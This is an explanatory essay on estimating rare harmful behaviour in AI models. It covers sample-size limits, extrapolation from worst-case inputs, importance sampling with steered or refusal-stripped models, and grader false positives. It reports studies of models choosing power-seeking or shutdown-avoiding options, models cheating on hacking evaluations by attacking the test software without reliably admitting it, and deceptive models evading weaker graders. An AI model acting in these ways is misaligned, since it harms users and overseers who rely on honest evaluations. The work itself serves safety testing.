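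Prompts that differ only in a name or a date probably behave much like copies of one prompt. Substantial rewording is more useful, since Angell and colleagues found that the elicitation probability can depend heavily on the wording.

An average over a mixed test can also hide a higher rate on one kind of task. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups as well, such as patients of one age or sex. If three million clean episodes cover 100 kinds of task equally, each kind has only 30,000, so the upper limit on its rate is one in 10,000.

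Somebody also has to judge the episodes. Butler and Finelli remarked that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. A person who spent five minutes on each of three million transcripts would need 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. In practice, programs do most of the grading, and if a grader misses half of the harmful acts at random, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

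Long tasks are the most expensive to test. Suppose a model works as an agent on tasks that take eight hours and cost $20 each. Three million of them would cost $60 million and take 24 million hours. A developer who could afford only 1,000 would end with an upper limit on the rate of three in 1,000, even if every trial were clean. Users will run fewer long tasks than short ones, so the tolerable rate per task is higher and fewer tests are needed. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a day would need 1.3 years, if each test still took a tenth of a second. They warned that the 1.3-year figure is optimistic, because systems that receive fewer inputs usually take longer over each one.

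### What the tester believed beforehand

A confidence limit uses only the test results. To calculate the probability that a model is safe, a tester also needs a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates of harmful acts before any testing. Littlewood and Strigini first tried a prior meant to express complete ignorance, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. Under this prior the 95% limit is again 3/*n*, but here there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower. After any clean run, the chance that the next run of the same length is also clean is about one half. After a million clean episodes, the chance of a billion more is about one in 1,000.

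They considered this prior unrealistic, because engineers always know something about a system. But with a more informed prior, reaching a strong conclusion requires starting with a strong belief. For example, suppose a tester watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. Under one prior that allows this conclusion, the tester must have believed before the test that the chance was 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

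A developer's record is one possible basis for a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of its *n* past uses, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe models in a row, this chance is 6/7, or about 86%, assuming the new model resembles the old ones.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* stresses that priors meant to express ignorance can disagree. After a million clean episodes, the prior that treats all rates as equally plausible predicts an average of 1,000 harmful acts in the next billion episodes, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, predicts 500. The paper also warns against using the 95% limit as an estimate in later decisions. A developer who did so would rate a new model with a million clean episodes as ten times more dangerous than an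 old one with ten million, although neither has done any harm. The paper advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using everything known about the system to set the prior.

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to never commit some act or to commit it once in ten million episodes on average. A model that commits it at that rate would still get through a million episodes cleanly about 90% of the time, so a clean run of that length lowers the probability that the model commits the act only from 50% to 47.5%. After 30 million clean episodes, the probability would be about 5%.

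If a model completes 3/*p* episodes without the act occurring, the odds that its rate is *p* rather than zero fall by a factor of about 20. A positive result in the 1968 test changed the odds by a similar factor, 19, which was too little to overcome the rarity of killers. Testers of a model can always strengthen the evidence by running more episodes, but the number needed grows as the act becomes rarer, from 3,000 for an act that happens once in 1,000 episodes to three billion for one that happens once in a billion. Rarity therefore still limits prediction through the sample size required, at least for testers who have to wait for the act to occur and can't use methods such as importance sampling.

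## Can the chance of an act be estimated before the act is ever seen?

Inputs that draw only harmless answers in a test can still differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a harmful one. Several research groups have measured these probabilities and used them to estimate how often a model would do something it never did in their tests.

### Extending a trend from the worst inputs

In 2025 Anthropic published a method that starts from 100 to 1,000 test inputs and forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number. The tester first estimates the elicitation probability *p* of every test input and converts it to a score, using natural logarithms:

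*score = −log(−log p)*

The score rises with *p* but can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and plots each one against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. Among 1,000 inputs, the highest score marks the top 0.1% and the tenth highest marks the top 1%. The tester fits a straight line to the ten points and extends it to the top 0.001% to estimate the highest score among 100,000 inputs.

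The straight line is expected because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Anthropic's researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces a straight line on this plot.

Suppose the top 1% of inputs each have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10,000, and the top 0.1% each have at least one in 1,000. These two probabilities have scores of −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. For simplicity, the table extends a line through these two points rather than through ten.

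| Number of inputs | Score of the worst input | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2% |
| 1 million | −1.07 | 5% |
| 1 billion | −0.21 | 29% |

A tester who sampled each of the 1,000 inputs once would probably see no harmful answers. But the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 inputs would draw a harmful answer about one time in 50.

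The chance that a deployment produces any harm also depends on all the less dangerous inputs. Anthropic's researchers found that this chance can be high even when no single input is likely to elicit harm.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two Anthropic models from 2024, and to the base versions of both, which lack the training that turns a model into an assistant. In most of the tests, they calculated the probability of one specified harmful answer directly, in a single pass through the network, rather than by sampling answers. They then used a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and compared the forecast with the true figure.

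The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000.

The researchers compared this method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The log-normal forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten and were too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the line. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous because it falsely reassures developers. The gap widened when the researchers forecast how many requests would have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold. The line was off by about 0.8 powers of ten and the log-normal fit by 3.3 to 4.0. The bell curve's shape depends mostly on ordinary inputs, which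 are a poor guide to the worst ones.

A single specified answer poorly represents all the ways a model could help someone do harm. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those containing a keyword that signalled useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. But this task was easier because harmful answers had to be common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

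The method also worked on misaligned actions, which go against what a model's developers want. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy important information to the outside. When no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely choice, the method's forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.19 powers of ten, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

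Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast with sampled estimates of harm. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the test was lenient, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split put versions of nearly every original request in both.

None of this shows that a line fitted to 1,000 inputs holds for a billion. Anthropic's longest forecasts covered three powers of ten, and a forecast from 1,000 to a billion would cover six. The researchers think the longer forecast needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They also report that their forecasts tend to be a little too high, and more so as the forecasts get longer. Overestimates are the safer error, but they would make a forecast for a billion inputs less informative.

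Extrapolation also assumes that the worst inputs in a large deployment are dangerous for the same reasons as the worst inputs in the test. Suppose that one input in a million contains a phrase that always sets off a harmful act. A test of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly not include the phrase, and the top ten scores could still lie on a perfectly straight line. In the example above, the line predicts 5% for the worst of a million inputs, but there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the million always causes harm. The tester could not detect this from the test set, because every point on the line comes from a mechanism other than the phrase.

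### Sampling from a version that misbehaves more often

To estimate elicitation probabilities too small for ordinary sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old statistical technique that corrects each answer from an altered, more harmful model as follows:

*estimate = average over the sampled answers of [chance that the original model gives this answer ÷ chance that the altered model gives it] × [1 if the answer is harmful, 0 if not]*

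A tester with access to both versions can calculate these chances exactly. The network gives a probability for each token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

The correction makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer with probability *q* and the original gives it with probability *p*, each appearance of that answer counts for *p* ÷ *q*. The answer therefore contributes *q* × (*p* ÷ *q*) = *p* per sample on average. Adding up the contributions of all harmful answers gives the original model's total chance of harm.

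Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. About 500 of 1,000 samples from the altered model will be harmful. Counting each as 1/5,000 gives a total of 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original rate of one in 10,000. If the tester had drawn 1,000 samples from the original model instead, there would have been about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

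The calculation works only if the altered model can give every harmful answer that the original can. If it gives some of them very rarely, the estimate is still correct on average over many runs, but a tester does only one or a few, and most runs give a wrong estimate. Suppose that the original gives harmful answers one time in 10,000, split equally between two kinds, and that the altered model gives the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million times. In about 999 out of 1,000 runs of 1,000 samples, the second kind would never appear, and the estimate would be about half the true rate. In the remaining run, the estimate would be about 5%, which is 500 times too high.

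Angell and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into building a good altered model. They recorded the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference between the two averages back while the model was writing. This technique, called activation steering, needs no further training. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but also answers that the original model would almost never give, which add almost nothing to the estimate. The researchers softened the steering by blending the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or by letting the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests.

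For the harmful requests that the researchers had also sampled 10,000 times each, importance sampling came close to the brute-force figures with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and it could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The researchers also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Importance sampling saved more samples on sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

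At a rate of one in 10,000, however, 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the brute-force figure is itself rough. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also excluded from the comparison any request that drew no harmful answer in the 10,000 samples, though testers would need the method most for those requests.

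Some published estimates are far too small to check this way. For one request in the harassment category, importance sampling put Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at five in a trillion. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was exactly zero, but a mild rewording raised it to 14%. A zero means only that none of the samples was harmful, so it does not show how rare harmful answers are.

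*Weighted Ensemble Sampling*, a paper discussed below, reports a test of Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling method on one story-writing task with a true rate of about one in 80,000. The method's estimates varied more from run to run than ordinary sampling's would have with the same number of samples, and the paper's figures imply that it was only about 0.6 times as efficient. A competing team ran the test, using a single prompt on a tiny model, but the result shows that importance sampling can be less efficient than ordinary sampling.

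Building the altered model can also be difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies models that act as agents, notes that earlier methods need examples of the rare event to do this, and that finding those examples can itself be a rare-event problem. Refusals are an easier case because researchers already know how to weaken them. It is much less clear what to change in a model to make it commit a kind of sabotage that nobody has seen from it.

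### Working back from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), combine an altered model with extrapolation. They took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it from which the tendency to refuse had been largely stripped out. At each token, a network produces a raw number called a logit for every possible next token, and the software converts these to probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri blended the logits of the two versions:

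*blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × altered*

The blend is the altered model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The researchers found that, once the blend's rate of complying with a harmful request was below 50%, the logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. They measured the rate where it was high enough to observe and extended the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, it falls tenfold with every step of 0.2, so the line predicts 0.01% for the original model.

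They tested the method on requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, choosing those that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row. They then ran each request 100,000 times and measured how well each method separated the requests Qwen complied with at least once from those it always refused. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. The comparison with importance sampling was not quite even, because they sampled from the altered model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues had found necessary.

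The study used the AUC, which depends only on ranking, so a method that overstated every rate a hundredfold would score as well as an exact one. The result supports using the method to choose which requests to test further, but it gives weaker support for the estimated rates, which a developer needs to predict how many harmful answers a deployment will produce.

The straight line is also an empirical pattern without a theory behind it, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may break in other settings. With at most 100 runs at each blend, the lowest nonzero rate they can observe is 1%. An estimate of one in 100,000 therefore depends on the line staying straight down to a rate 1,000 times lower.

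### Spending more samples on suspicious answers

An altered model can be a poor guide to how the original goes wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the original. Their method, adapted from physical simulations, pauses the model several times while it is writing and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones. Each answer carries a share of the total probability, and when an answer is copied, the copies split its share.

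Suppose a model is partway through 1,000 answers, each with a 1/1,000 share of the total probability, and ten look suspicious. The method makes 50 copies of each of the ten, and every copy has a share of 1/50,000. It cuts the other 990 answers to 500 and raises their shares to compensate. The model then finishes all 1,000 answers, continuing each copy independently. If five of the copies and none of the other answers end in harm, the estimated chance of harm is 5/50,000, or one in 10,000.

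Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, though bad grouping makes it less precise. They tested the method on a model with only 33 million weights, using a prompt that led to toxic stories at a rate of 1.24 in 100,000, as estimated from about a million ordinary samples. Their best version, which grouped answers first by the network's internal activity and later by a toxicity score, was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, and random grouping needed more than five times as many. Even the best version was unreliable in a single run of about 14,000 samples, because its estimates typically varied by more than the rate itself.

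They also tested two larger open models on harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B on disinformation, the average of five runs was within 14% of the brute-force rate, compared with 31% for importance sampling. But the brute-force rate was 2.6%, which is not very rare. Five runs of ordinary sampling with the same budget would have produced about 130 harmful answers, enough to estimate the rate to within about 9%.

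The method has a clearer advantage when someone changes the definition of harm after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000, and recalculated the estimates from the samples they already had. The new estimates from their method were within about 14% of the true rate, and most were within about 2%. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because its altered model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. This advantage matters in practice because safety teams revise their definitions as new risks come to light.

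### How rare an act has anyone checked?

To check an estimate, researchers need the true rate, which they have so far obtained by brute force. The table shows how far those checks went.

| Method | Source | Models | Largest direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the worst inputs | Anthropic | Claude models from 2024 | Worst of 90,000 inputs |
| Importance sampling | Angell and colleagues | Five open models with up to about 14 billion weights | 10,000 answers per request |
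| Logit path extrapolation | Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | 100,000 answers per request |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Liu and colleagues | A 33-million-weight story model and two open models with 7 to 8 billion weights | About a million stories; 10,000 answers per request |

A large developer could run far bigger checks on short answers, perhaps with hundreds of millions of samples. The methods are most useful for rates too low for even those checks to measure, and for long tasks that nobody can run more than a few thousand times. If a method is accurate at one in 10,000, that is some reason to trust it at one in ten million, but the reason weakens with each power of ten. Agreement between methods that make different assumptions would be a further reason for trust, since a bend in the logit line would not necessarily affect importance sampling.

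Work on larger models has begun. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often ten open models and two frontier models (the most advanced of their time) use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between the sets of prompts the researchers assumed users would send. Extreme resource use is easier to measure than most harms because a program can count it without judging what an answer means.

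### Reading the probability from inside the network

The methods described so far all need some harmful answers, or at least answers with a measurable chance of being harmful. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography. Sampling and searching cannot practically find an input that produces one particular output, but the chance of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's results as random.

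The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a second example, which shows how much computing such reasoning could save. Suppose that an act counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, that each holds once in a million times, and that the network's structure shows them to be independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. A tester can estimate the three rates from about three million samples in total, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

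This estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single cause, such as an unusual request, tends to bring about all three together, the true chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The tester therefore has to understand the network well enough to know which of its parts vary together.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested an early version of the idea on language models with one, two and four layers (successive stages of calculation). They estimated how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token next. They measured the true rates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, using about four billion samples, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

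One of Wu and Hilton's methods splits the network's final internal state for each input into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 1,000 inputs into a million combinations, and the method counts how many would produce a given token. It assumes the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton compared it with two forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs that make the token more likely and then correct for that bias. Both gave better estimates, and all three methods beat ordinary sampling.

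The test setting was very different from the harmful situations that worry developers. The center notes that a filter could easily block any single dangerous token, while the behaviour the center fears would occur over long stretches of text or through actions in the world. Each word in the test inputs was also independent of the others, unlike in real text.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, raise a problem with the ranking. Wu and Hilton used a score that becomes infinite when a method returns zero, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers. A tester would not have those answers in practice, so part of importance sampling's lead may come from a correction the tester could not make.

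Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Wu and Hilton's score penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. Which method performs best depends on this choice. With roughly equal penalties, a new method from Parulekar and Liu did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. The method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion chance is nine successive one-in-ten chances. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's pairing method could do best, because its estimates tend to be too high. A regulator worried about catastrophe and a developer deciding where to send a limited team of reviewers could therefore reasonably prefer different estimators.

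The Alignment Research Center has since moved to simpler networks, as Jacob Hilton explains in his talk *Low probability estimation*. It now aims to show that reasoning from a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reached part of that goal for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Without running the network on any input, the method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs as a whole, including their average and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description, through to the output.

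The researchers tested the new method on rare events in networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples. Ordinary sampling with that much computing cannot usefully estimate the chance of events much rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000, and it remained better than the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. Its advantage shrank as the networks grew deeper.

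These networks were untrained, however, with random weights. Wu and colleagues name trained networks as a key open challenge. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make subtle relationships between parts of a network matter a great deal, and the present method ignores most of them. The center suspects the method will need some form of advice about which relationships to track, updated at every step of training, but has not yet built this.

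Paul Christiano, who came back in 2026 to lead the center, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the only way to learn how often a current model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem is to "run it and see how often it gets the answer right". Christiano thinks that good explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but that finding them is probably not practical. He gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

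## Do false positives disappear when the thing tested is a model?

Repeated sampling removes the uncertainty that comes from having a single trial per person. But every estimate of how often a model misbehaves depends on a grader, usually another language model, to decide which episodes count as misbehaviour. The grader can still flag a harmless episode as harmful, and a developer or regulator can still judge a harmless model dangerous.

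### One real case among a hundred false ones

Suppose a model commits a harmful act once in a million episodes, and a tester runs a million episodes. The grader catches every harmful act and wrongly flags one harmless episode in 10,000. On average it will flag the one real case and about 100 harmless episodes, so about 1% of its flags are correct. The figure for the 1968 test for future killers was 1.9%. The grader's false positive rate is 500 times lower than that test's, but the harmful act is 1,000 times rarer.

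The table shows what the same grader would do in a million episodes at other true rates.

| True rate of harmful acts | Real cases | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 100 | 1% |

If a tester reported the flagged rate as the model's rate of harmful acts, the estimate would be almost exactly right in the top row and about 100 times too high in the bottom row.

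Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. A language model labels a daily sample of posts so that the company can estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The measured share depends on the labeller's errors as follows:

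*measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)*

If 0.1% of views go to such content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views, about half of its flags are false and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. Missed violations distort the estimate much less, since missing 10% of them lowers it by only 10%. The team therefore words the labeller's instructions to minimise false positives while still catching an acceptable share of violations.

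Some published graders make far more errors than one in 10,000. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looks for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, and its grader wrongly flagged eight of 137 harmless add-ons, or 5.8%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, a model judging whether conversations were tests labeled 5.38% of real user conversations as tests. Both rates are close to the 5% assumed in the 1968 example.

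### Subtracting the false flags

If a tester knows how often a grader errs, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the measured rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that act as judges:

*true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)*

The correction works well for common events. The grader in *Agent Skills in the Wild* flagged 26.1% of add-ons, and the correction changed this only to 26.5% because missed flaws and false flags nearly cancelled out. If only one add-on in 1,000 had a flaw, the same grader would flag 5.9% of all add-ons, nearly 60 times the true rate.

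In the million-episode example, the formula subtracts 100 false flags from 101 and correctly leaves one. But the number of false flags would vary by about ten either way from one test to the next, which is enough to hide a single real case. The tester would also need to know the grader's false positive rate to within about 1%. Measuring it that precisely takes about 10,000 false flags, so people would have to check about 100 million harmless episodes by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell the two kinds of case apart, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

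A grader that flags nothing creates a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge had a sensitivity of about 0.2, and in one test it raised no flags. The formula cannot recover the true rate from that result, because nearly any low rate could have produced it. A tester can still use the rule of three, but a sensitivity of 0.2 raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to 15/*n*, even if the misses are random. If the grader always misses one kind of act, even a large number of clean episodes cannot limit how often that kind occurs.

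### Scores that hide the problem

Accuracy is a misleading way to compare graders of rare acts. A grader that never flagged anything would be more accurate than the one in the million-episode example, just as declaring everybody harmless was more accurate than using the 1968 test.

The AUC, often called the AUROC in AI research, measures how well a tool ranks cases. It can also mislead when harmful acts are rare. If a tool with an AUC of 0.99 scored a million episodes, only one of them harmful, an average of 10,000 harmless episodes would score higher than the harmful one.

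Two graders with the same AUC can also differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one grader scores 99% of harmful acts above every harmless episode and the remaining 1% below all of them. A second scores every harmful act just below the top 1% of harmless episodes. Both have an AUC of 0.99. Someone who reads the million episodes from the highest score down would find the harmful act first 99 times out of 100 with the first grader, but only after 10,000 harmless episodes with the second.

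Testers should report a grader's sensitivity at a stated, very low false positive rate, along with its positive predictive value (also called precision) at the base rates they expect. They should also say how many harmless episodes they used to measure the false positive rate. By the rule of three, a grader with no false flags in 10,000 harmless episodes could still have a false positive rate of three in 10,000, or 300 false flags per million harmless episodes.

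### Second opinions

One way to reduce false positives is to have a second grader check every flag. If its errors were independent of the first grader's and equally rare, it would repeat only one in 10,000 false flags, and almost every episode flagged twice would be a real case. Regrading a transcript with the same model doesn't provide this independence, because the model will often misread the same passage in the same way.

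Using a different model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

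Other work supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

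None of these studies tested graders of harmful episodes. A grader that answers yes or no can give only one wrong answer on each episode, so a tester needs to know how often the second grader also errs on the episodes that the first one wrongly flagged. If the second grader repeats half of the 100 false flags in the example, 50 remain and only 2% of the flags are correct.

Shared errors can also hide real cases. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A grader may likewise fail to flag misconduct by a closely related model.

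### Reading the flagged episodes

People can also read the flagged episodes. At five minutes each, the 101 episodes would take one person about eight and a half hours. The reader can look for the harmful act in the transcript because the episode has already finished, whereas a court cannot check a prediction of murder this way because the murder has not happened. A grader whose flags are 99% wrong can therefore still be useful, since it reduces the number of episodes to read from a million to about a hundred.

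A billion episodes would produce about 100,000 false flags, which would take one person four years to review. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly confirm one false flag in 100, about half of the confirmed cases in the example would be false. Reviewing only the flagged episodes would not find the harmful acts that the grader missed.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used automated grading and manual checks to find models that broke the rules of simulated hacking tasks, for example by attacking the test software to get the answer. AISI revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on cases that people had found. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds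 because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

A flagged rate is a lower bound only if false flags are rarer than missed cases. That is plausible for a common behaviour and a well-checked monitor. If the same monitor were looking for a one-in-a-million act, one false flag in 10,000 episodes would push the flagged rate far above the true rate, and only the confirmed cases would give a lower bound. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing estimates of what models can do, and says that this review delays reliable results. Asking the models whether they had cheated could not replace the review, because their answers did not consistently reveal cheating.

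The Alignment Research Center raises a harder case, in which a weaker, trusted model grades a stronger one. The stronger model might choose a harmful act that the weaker one can't recognise. The center suggests giving the grader more time, letting it question the stronger model, and having it flag anything it doesn't understand, though this last measure will also raise more false alarms.

### Is the whole model dangerous?

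If reviewers confirm a harmful act, they know the model can commit it. It is harder to judge a trait that no transcript has shown, such as a hidden goal that the model would pursue only in real use. A test for such a trait sorts models into dangerous and harmless, much as the 1968 test sorted people, and what its result means depends on the share of models that are dangerous. Suppose the test has the 1968 figures of 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

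| Assumed share of models that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The Swedish researchers who built the violence checklist could look up the convictions of 13,806 former patients. There are far fewer advanced models, and many share similar training data and methods, so they are not independent examples. Even if 30 independent models had all proved harmless, the 95% upper limit on the share of dangerous models would be about 10%. The next generation might also differ from all 30.

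The base rate also depends on the definition of danger. If any model that ever tries to cheat counts as dangerous, every model AISI analysed was dangerous, and a flag would not help anyone decide which of them to worry about. If only a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe counts, there are no confirmed examples, so nobody can measure the base rate or the test's sensitivity. Researchers can train models to misbehave and see whether the test catches them, but a flaw that arises by accident may look different.

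Grading errors add to this uncertainty. The Alignment Research Center hopes to distinguish deceptive models from benign ones because a deceptive model should occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to do harm. It warns that this won't work if the grader's false alarms are more common than the model's slips. If a deceptive model slips once in a million episodes and the grader wrongly flags one episode in 10,000, the deceptive model will get an average of 101 flags per million episodes and the benign one 100. Even a tester who knew the false positive rate exactly would need about 400 million episodes to clearly distinguish the extra flags from chance variation. Reading the flagged episodes would reveal the difference much sooner, as long as the reviewers could recognise the harmful act.

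### What a mistake costs

Livermore and colleagues considered it impossible to justify confining about 54 harmless people for each killer. A similar ratio might be acceptable for models, because a false positive usually leads to a delayed release or another round of training.

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two mistakes:

*delay the release if the chance of danger is above C ÷ (C + H)*

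Here *C* is the loss from delaying a harmless model and *H* is the loss from releasing a dangerous one. If *H* is 100 times *C*, the threshold is 1/101, about 1%. A flagged model with a 1.9% chance of being dangerous would be worth delaying.

Meyerson (2009) argues in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures* that governments may not decide whom to detain by weighing costs and benefits. They may do so when they set a minimum driving age or restrict ownership of dangerous dog breeds, even though such rules burden some people who pose no danger. But detention takes away a fundamental liberty, often falls on unpopular groups, and treats people who could choose not to cause harm as if they had no choice. Meyerson considers the mistaken detention of a harmless person an injustice by the state that gains in public safety can't offset.

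On this view, the public should bear most of the risk of error when the state wants to detain someone. Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, say the right balance of errors also depends on the setting. They think avoiding false positives matters most when the state wants to hold people beyond a proportionate sentence, and less for parole, where a prisoner wrongly denied release is still serving the original sentence.

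Withholding a model resembles the restrictions that Meyerson accepts more than it resembles detention. The developer loses money and users lose a useful product, but nobody loses their liberty. The comparison would be less simple if models have interests that matter morally, which philosophers dispute. Delaying a release may also hold back medical research or security work, and frequent false alarms may lead developers to ignore the test. The public would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model, so a developer that alone chose the threshold for withholding it might set it too high.

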